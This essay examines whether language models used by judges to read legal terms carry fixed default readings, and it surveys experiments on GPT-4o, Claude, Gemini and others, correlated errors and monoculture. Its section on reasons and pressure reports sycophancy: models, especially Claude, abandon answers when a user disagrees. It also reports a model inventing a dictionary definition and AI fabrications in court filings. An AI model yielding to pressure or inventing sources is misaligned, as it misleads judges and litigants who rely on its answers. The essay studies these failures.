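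One result goes against a simple version of the trained-prior account. Models were probably trained on far more American than Irish law, so on that account their leanings on American cases should be harder to shift. But in 34 of 40 comparisons, the quality of the advocate mattered more in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as tentative evidence that models respond to legal content, which they can evaluate better when their training covered more of the relevant law. The study used only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from the particular cases chosen.

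### Reasons and pressure

A change of answer is a good sign only if an argument's content caused it. A model may instead change its answer because someone objected. Suttle and Lillis came close to separating these causes. They had each model decide on the facts alone, then showed it an argument for the other party written by GPT-5.1.

They presented the argument in two ways. One was a new prompt that gave the facts and the argument but didn't indicate how the model had decided before. The other was a prompt containing the earlier exchange, including the model's answer, with the argument as the user's reply. The table shows how often the models changed their answers, with ranges covering two reasoning settings.

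| Model | Argument in a new prompt | Argument as a reply to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when the argument appeared in a new prompt, but usually did when the same argument came from a user who disagreed with the model. The extra changes therefore look like yielding to pressure, and a judge who disputes a chatbot's reading until it concedes learns very little about the reading. Suttle and Lillis attribute the changes to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. They found that giving the model arguments from two advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user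 to agree with.

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B, by contrast, were less likely to change their answers once those answers were in the conversation. This is the result closest to premature closure, since the same argument had less effect after the model had answered. For GPT-5.1, however, changes were so rare in both versions that Suttle and Lillis are reluctant to draw firm conclusions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its answers in either version. At its higher reasoning setting, it changed 7% of them after a new prompt, no more than ordinary variation between runs could produce. It may have judged the cases soundly or held a prior that even a capable advocate couldn't shift.

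Other tests suggest that the models respond partly to reasons and partly to something else. Suttle and Lillis had the same advocate model argue against itself and gave one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed version won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin, so the content of the arguments had some effect.

But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments only partly agreed with the models' rankings. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate, as the models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, as the models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Some of the model judges also seemed to respond to the number of separate points a side made, which is not a legal reason to prefer it. The Qwen models tended to favour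 the side that made more points, and Gemini 3 Pro the side that made fewer.

### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with those judges. The case closely followed a real appeal by a Yugoslav general who had been convicted of aiding and abetting war crimes after supplying an army that committed atrocities. The question on appeal was whether the crime required him to have "specifically directed" his help towards the atrocities.

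The experiment varied an earlier appeals court decision and the defendant. The earlier decision held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, or that it was essential, which supported reversal. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the question.

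GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent supported conviction, it upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs. With the same precedent and a sympathetic defendant, the federal judges upheld it only about 40% of the time. The defendant's character did not significantly affect GPT-4o's decisions.

Precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but less than "follows precedent" might suggest. When precedent favoured reversal, the rate at which the model upheld the conviction fell by about 22 percentage points, to roughly three quarters. The precedent was only persuasive, so the model was free to depart from it. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because most appeals fail and its training text would reflect that. This leaning persisted even though every prompt contained briefs from both sides, a procedure that is supposed to prevent premature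 closure.

They then changed the instructions to see whether GPT-4o would decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's remorse in its explanations but dismissed it, and the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made much difference.

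Another attempt used Fuller's story *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the story and asked how each judge would decide the version of the war crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. The model predicted two votes to uphold the conviction, two to reverse it and one abstention.

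GPT-4o could describe how someone else would overturn the conviction, but when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld it every time and changed only its explanation. As a legal realist, for example, it discussed policy and the realities of war, then used them to support the same result.

Changing GPT-4o's role had more effect. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it disagreed with the conviction much more often if the precedent supported reversal. The defendant's character now mattered too, but the direction of the effect is unclear. They report that GPT-4o agreed more with convicting the sympathetic defendant, yet they liken this to the judges, who were harsher on the unsympathetic one. Giving GPT-4o the role of a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing.

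The scholar and the appeal judge had the same evidence and briefs, so a hasty response to the early evidence doesn't explain why they differed. A trained association between appeal judges and upholding decisions explains it better. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that GPT-4o is indifferent to sympathy because its training text mostly repeats the official story that judges apply clear rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this against the training data.

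They also suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about sympathy because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That is hard to reconcile with their own description, in which the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full. Among newer models that could read everything, Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy and Gemini 3 Pro did not, so the official story evidently doesn't lead every model to judge the same way.

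When the original experiment was repeated later with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, but the overall pattern held. So a model's prior can be stable across many runs even when its individual decisions aren't.

### Using a model to argue both sides

Waldon and colleagues propose that judges stop asking models what a phrase means and instead debate with them to find arguments the judges have missed. They call this the dialectical use of AI, and they demonstrated it on "physically restrained", the phrase from *Deleon*.

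They first asked Ministral, a model from Mistral, for the strongest argument that, in ordinary English, the phrase requires tangible force through bodily contact or some device. Its response had six points. It included natural examples, such as police physically restraining a protester, and the observation that people contrast physical restraint with psychological restraint. It also included a quotation from a Merriam-Webster definition that doesn't exist and a claim that the phrase had no widely accepted alternative interpretation.

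In a new chat, they asked for the strongest argument against the same claim, and Ministral produced an alternative after all. It suggested that a child whose parents tell him to stay in his room is physically restrained although nobody touches him, and that so is a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room. When they asked for a definition to fit these examples, Ministral wrote that the phrase requires only that something prevents a person from moving or acting freely.

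Waldon and colleagues doubt that ordinary speakers would accept those examples, but they found a real ambiguity behind the two answers. An adverb before "restrained" can describe how someone holds another person back, or the kind of behaviour in which a person shows restraint. When a Senate committee chairman "verbally restrained" a colleague who wanted a fistfight, he used words to stop him, whereas a "verbally restrained" baseball pitcher is careful about what he says. Similarly, "physically restrained" can mean that someone used physical means to hold a person back, or that the person limited his own movements.

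A cashier who stands still at gunpoint fits the second meaning much better than the first. Waldon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the sentencing guidelines use the first, because the provision also covers victims whom a robber "abducted", and abduction, like the examples in the official commentary, is something one person does to another. Newsom reached the same result because he thought the phrase ordinarily required physical force, whereas they choose that meaning from two based on context. In April 2025, after they submitted their analysis, the US Sentencing Commission proposed an amendment that would require "physical contact or confinement".

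The demonstration addresses the judge's premature closure, not the model's. Newsom's direct questions only confirmed what he already thought, and asking once for the opposing case would have given him an argument to test that view against.

The exercise doesn't change the model's default. If the judge opened a new chat and asked what "physically restrained" means, she would get an answer drawn from the same probabilities as before. But the exercise does clarify what a trained prior is, at least in this case. The model could produce the less likely reading, but the direct question didn't bring it out.

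Such an exercise is of limited use to a judge. A model will usually produce a case against any claim, sound or not, so its ability to argue for a reading is no evidence that ordinary people share it. Ministral also didn't state the ambiguity. Waldon and colleagues, most of whom are linguists, worked it out from grammar and real examples, and a busy judge might have dismissed the child in his room as silly and moved on.

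They mention that a judge could then ask a model to weigh the two arguments. That would return the model to the role of judge, and its default reading could again determine the result.

### Judges have priors too

One objection is that judges also bring leanings to a case, from law school, practice and the culture they grew up in. Fuller and Randall's argument depends on this, because a pattern is familiar only to someone who has seen it before. Premature closure in a person therefore starts with something much like a model's trained prior.

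The war crimes experiment supports the objection. Spamann and Klöhn also gave the case to 91 law students, who followed precedent and ignored sympathy much as GPT-4o did. Students and judges read the same materials but responded to them differently, presumably because of what they had learned before. Posner and Saran suggest, for example, that students may not realise how rarely appeals succeed, since their courses concentrate on striking cases in which the appeals court reversed the trial court.

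A judge whom a lawyer persuades that "landscaping" includes practical work can remember the argument when the word comes up again, but a model that accepts the same argument starts the next case without it. Judges' priors also vary from person to person, whereas copies of a model would all vote from the same priors.

This contrast is easy to overstate, since courts can also be slow to learn. The panel in *Deleon* followed a 1994 reading that all three judges thought was wrong. But the judges could say so in published opinions and give the next litigant reasons to challenge it.

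Developers can retrain a model, and defaults do change between versions, so another objection is that a model's default isn't permanent. But retraining replaces one default with another, outside the case and without the parties. Someone also has to choose which reading the new training should favour, which is the question in dispute.

Posner and Saran explain why retraining a model to resemble human judges would be hard. The federal judges' decisions varied with sympathy, but none of their written explanations mentioned it. A model trained on published opinions would learn the reasons judges give, which may not be their actual reasons for deciding. Developers would also have to make contestable choices about which cases to include and how to measure success. Posner and Saran acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained this way.

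### Whether both processes operate

Most plausibly, both processes operate, at different stages. Training gives the model a leaning before it sees the case. Text already in the conversation can then strengthen that leaning, as when ChatGPT's first definition of landscaping shaped its verdict on the trampoline. The resistance of DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B after they had stated an answer also fits this view.

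The evidence is stronger for the trained prior than for the later hardening. A trained prior follows from how models work, and it appears in tests with no case to judge. The later hardening depends on the model, and an earlier answer actually made Claude easier to sway. So premature closure can happen in a conversation with some models, but it is a poor general name for a default reading.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a reading has hardened during a conversation, a judge can undo that by starting a new chat, but the trained prior will return at full strength. Putting both sides' arguments into one fresh prompt avoids the hardening and reduces the pressure on the model to agree with the user. It also gives the arguments their best chance of overcoming the prior, although in the trials with competing advocates even the leading models still favoured one party in most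 of the cases.

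## What follows when every copy of a model has the same default

A second copy of a model adds a vote from the same trained prior, whereas a second judge, on a panel or on appeal, might have started from a different reading.

### What another vote is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much a set of overlapping answers is worth. Take n equally accurate voters, and let r be the correlation between any two of their votes, which is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of these votes is only as steady as the average of

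n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. For nine votes with r = 0.8, it is 9 / 7.4, or about 1.2. Enlarging the panel hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

The usual argument for panels goes back to a theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority is right more often than any single voter. For nine judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least five are right is

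Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73

If one copy of a model is right 60% of the time, nine identical copies that always answer alike are also right 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer and that all nine judges are equally likely to find it. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges would be right 27% of the time.

Real copies don't always answer alike, because sampling is partly random. Suppose a model's default is right on 60% of questions, and the model gives that default 70% of the time on each question. A single answer is then right 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A majority vote of nine copies is right 58% of the time. With more copies, accuracy approaches 60%, because voting reduces the random variation but doesn't correct the default.

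In this example, the correlation between the copies' errors is only about 0.15, so the formula gives nine copies about four effective votes. A court might mistake their disagreements for independent judgment, although all nine lean the same way on every question. The effective number describes how far noise averages out, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cautions that it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

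### Appeals to the same model

Suppose a model decides a coverage dispute and the loser appeals to another copy, which gets the same file. If the model adopts one reading in 90% of runs, the appeal has a 10% chance of reversing a decision that followed that reading and a 90% chance of reversing one that didn't. Appeals would undo most departures from the default, whether or not the default was right.

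A real appeal also lets the losing side explain what went wrong. That could help if the first copy overlooked a clause, and argument does change some models' answers. But asking a model to act as an appeal judge may introduce a separate bias, as seemed to happen when GPT-4o kept upholding a war crimes conviction.

Copies might also correct one another by talking before they vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about little-known scientific topics. They gave some panel members true background beliefs and others false ones, had them read a debate, and let them deliberate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% during deliberation, which could be due to chance. In seven-member panels drawn from five models by three companies, it rose from 58%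 to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

The copies tended to follow the majority. Those in the minority after the debate switched sides 16.5% of the time when their beliefs were true and 8.6% of the time when their beliefs were false. In the mixed panels, minority members with false beliefs were more likely to switch than those with true beliefs. Enlarging the panels from three members to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

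Giving copies of one model different instructions may not be a substitute for using different models. In one test in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), copies of Google's Gemma worked on hard mathematics problems. Copies told to be careful, critical or concise, each at a different temperature, scored at most 63.7% by majority vote, compared with 67.9% for copies with the same instructions.

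### When the advocates are copies too

Lawyers on both sides may draft their arguments with the same model that the judge consults. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, ran a similar experiment in which three copies of GPT-5.5 played a skeptic, an advocate and an expert. The copies decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and could revise their answers after reading one another's arguments.

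Across six sets of claims, the correlation between the errors of the advocate copy and the expert copy ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. Between the skeptic and the advocate, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, so telling a copy to be skeptical made its errors somewhat independent on some tasks and barely independent on others. In the second round, the copies mostly wrote arguments close to their earlier ones. When Ji tried eight sets of instructions on 120 claims, the panel got 49 of the claims wrong under all eight.

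Ji points out that copies reading the same evidence can't supply a source that none of them has. Human lawyers can find new evidence, for example by photographing the retaining wall around a trampoline. Ji's advocate was also free to reject a claim, unlike a lawyer with a client. The experiment is therefore more informative about arguments over agreed facts, and many disputes about a word are of that kind.

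Copies of a model may also overlook the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five companies' models on 195 questions that the New York Times had put to invited writers. It found that 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even among essays that defended the same position, which is closer to an advocate's job, 41% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

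When the researchers asked for varied essays, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those made by just one person. An unusual argument can win a case, but a judge may never see it if the judge and the lawyers consult the same model.

Instructing copies to disagree mainly changes their tone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 questions of opinion. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model described 12% of their replies as leaning towards disagreement, while models from different families described 44% that way. But in every kind of committee, members kept their original answers in more than 92% of comparisons, so mixing models produced more open disagreement but few changed answers.

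### Panels from different companies

If copies add so little, a court might consult models from several companies instead. The best test of this for ordinary meaning is Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the most common answer among 100 people, so the test reflects how ordinary readers understand language.

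The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies, so a court can't ensure that models are independent by checking who made each one.

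More capable models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after accounting for models made by the same company. The paper also found that a model used to grade others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers right when it shared their mistakes. A court that used a model to check an AI-drafted brief could miss mistakes for the same reason.

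Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models' votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Allowing for the difficulty of the questions hardly reduced the correlation. Some of it could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same items.

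Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second test, about the safety of answers. Adding models whose errors are more independent helps only if it doesn't lower accuracy too much.

Mixed panels can still be worth consulting. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any finding that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects and on which models and questions one compares. These studies didn't test disputed legal terms. The closest legal evidence is that GPT-4o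 and Claude 3.5 favoured the same party in 79% of comparisons in split appeals.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for the wider problem of many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar systems. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would.

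Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of candidates. If 20 firms ranked candidates at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the gap isn't all error. The legal equivalent would be a policyholder who would lose in every court because their reading of a clause, though reasonable, is unusual.

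### How a default could become entrenched

A default reading could also outlast the case in which a judge relies on it. The judge could quote the reading in her opinion, later courts could follow that opinion, and the next model could be trained on it. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Models' answers are already entering court documents. Newsom's concurrences reproduce them, and AI-written text also reaches courts in less careful ways. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of these involve judges' own orders, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts 16 such judges as of April 2026. These totals include only errors that somebody caught. A plausible reading of "landscaping" taken from a model would be harder to catch than an invented case, which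 anyone can look up.

Courts know that an early ruling can close a question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the equivalent in language models interpretive lock-in. They note that judges can postpone closing a question by deciding only the dispute in front of them, as the court in *Snell* did, or by declining to decide at all.

The return from opinions to models is harder to observe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of many users who consult one AI system that also learns from them. Each side treats the other's belief as fresh evidence, although it already contains some of their own, so they count the same evidence twice. If N − 1 users each give the system's belief a weight of λ₂, and the system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, the group settles on a false belief when

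(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. But the users in the model never talk to one another, while litigants have a strong incentive to attack a reading that hurts them.

Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. This is some evidence of a feedback loop, but the data cover general conversation, and a new version may also attract people who want different things.

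In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro argues that AI-generated text will saturate the collections on which later models train, and that the resulting decay will eliminate marginal legal claims first, including those "upon which life and liberty depend". He argues more broadly that models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, so using them to interpret law is a category error that better technology can't fix. He faults originalism, which ties a law's meaning to historical usage, because it gives no grounds for rejecting machines that measure usage.

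Repeating one default reading could narrow the law whether or not the model understands the text. A model without any understanding could also preserve many readings if its developers chose the training text well. Researchers have shown that models can deteriorate when they train on other models' output, which makes this narrowing plausible. But none of these works traces a legal reading from a model into a judicial opinion and then into a later model.

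*Snell* would be a good case for testing whether newer models repeat older models' answers. ChatGPT's answer about the trampoline has been public since May 2024, along with much commentary quoting it. If a newer model answers that a trampoline can be landscaping, it may be repeating its predecessor. Researchers could compare models trained before and after the opinion, using similar words that no judge has asked about as a control.

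### The case for uniform answers

Differences between judges can also be unfair to customers. If 60 judges out of 100 would find coverage and 40 would not, two customers with the same policy and the same trampoline will get different results 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) when their cases go to different judges, and neither can do anything about it. A single model with fixed settings would treat them alike. GPT-5, for example, applied the Wyoming accident rule the same way in every run.

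Uniform answers would also make the law easier to predict. A business could check how courts will read a clause before signing and rewrite it if it doesn't like the answer. This helps insurers more than their customers, who usually have to take the policy as written. An insurer can test a hundred versions of an exclusion and keep the one whose default reading suits it.

Another advantage is that a known error could be corrected everywhere at once, whereas a mistaken precedent may survive for decades in one part of the country. But someone has to notice the error first, and disagreement often draws attention to it. When federal appeals courts split over "physically restrained", lawyers and the Sentencing Commission could see that the phrase was causing trouble. If every court had relied on one model from the start, there might have been no split to notice. The correction would also come too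 late for people who had already lost, unless a court reopened their cases.

Human judges don't vote independently of one another either. They attend similar law schools, read the same precedents and hear the same arguments. In the accident experiment, the Kansas cap on damages was the expected result in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many of the judges thought it unjust to limit a badly injured passenger's compensation. If so, the judges shared a leaning, and the votes of nine such judges would provide less information than nine independent votes.

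By a rough estimate from Kohli's study, ten people drawn from those who had answered the same questions were equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable members of one pool, so it may overstate the independence of judges who share a profession and talk to one another.

Posner and Saran also question whether all the judges' departures from the expected result were mistakes. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages, and legal realists argue that judges who bend a rule to do justice help the law develop. On that view, a model that applies every rule as written could make courts more consistent but slow the law's improvement.

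Courts already make answers uniform through precedent, but usually only after lawyers have argued the point. A default shared by every copy of a model makes answers uniform before that argument takes place. This does little harm where the law is settled, but on unsettled questions a court could let judges reach their own readings first and then use precedent to choose between them.
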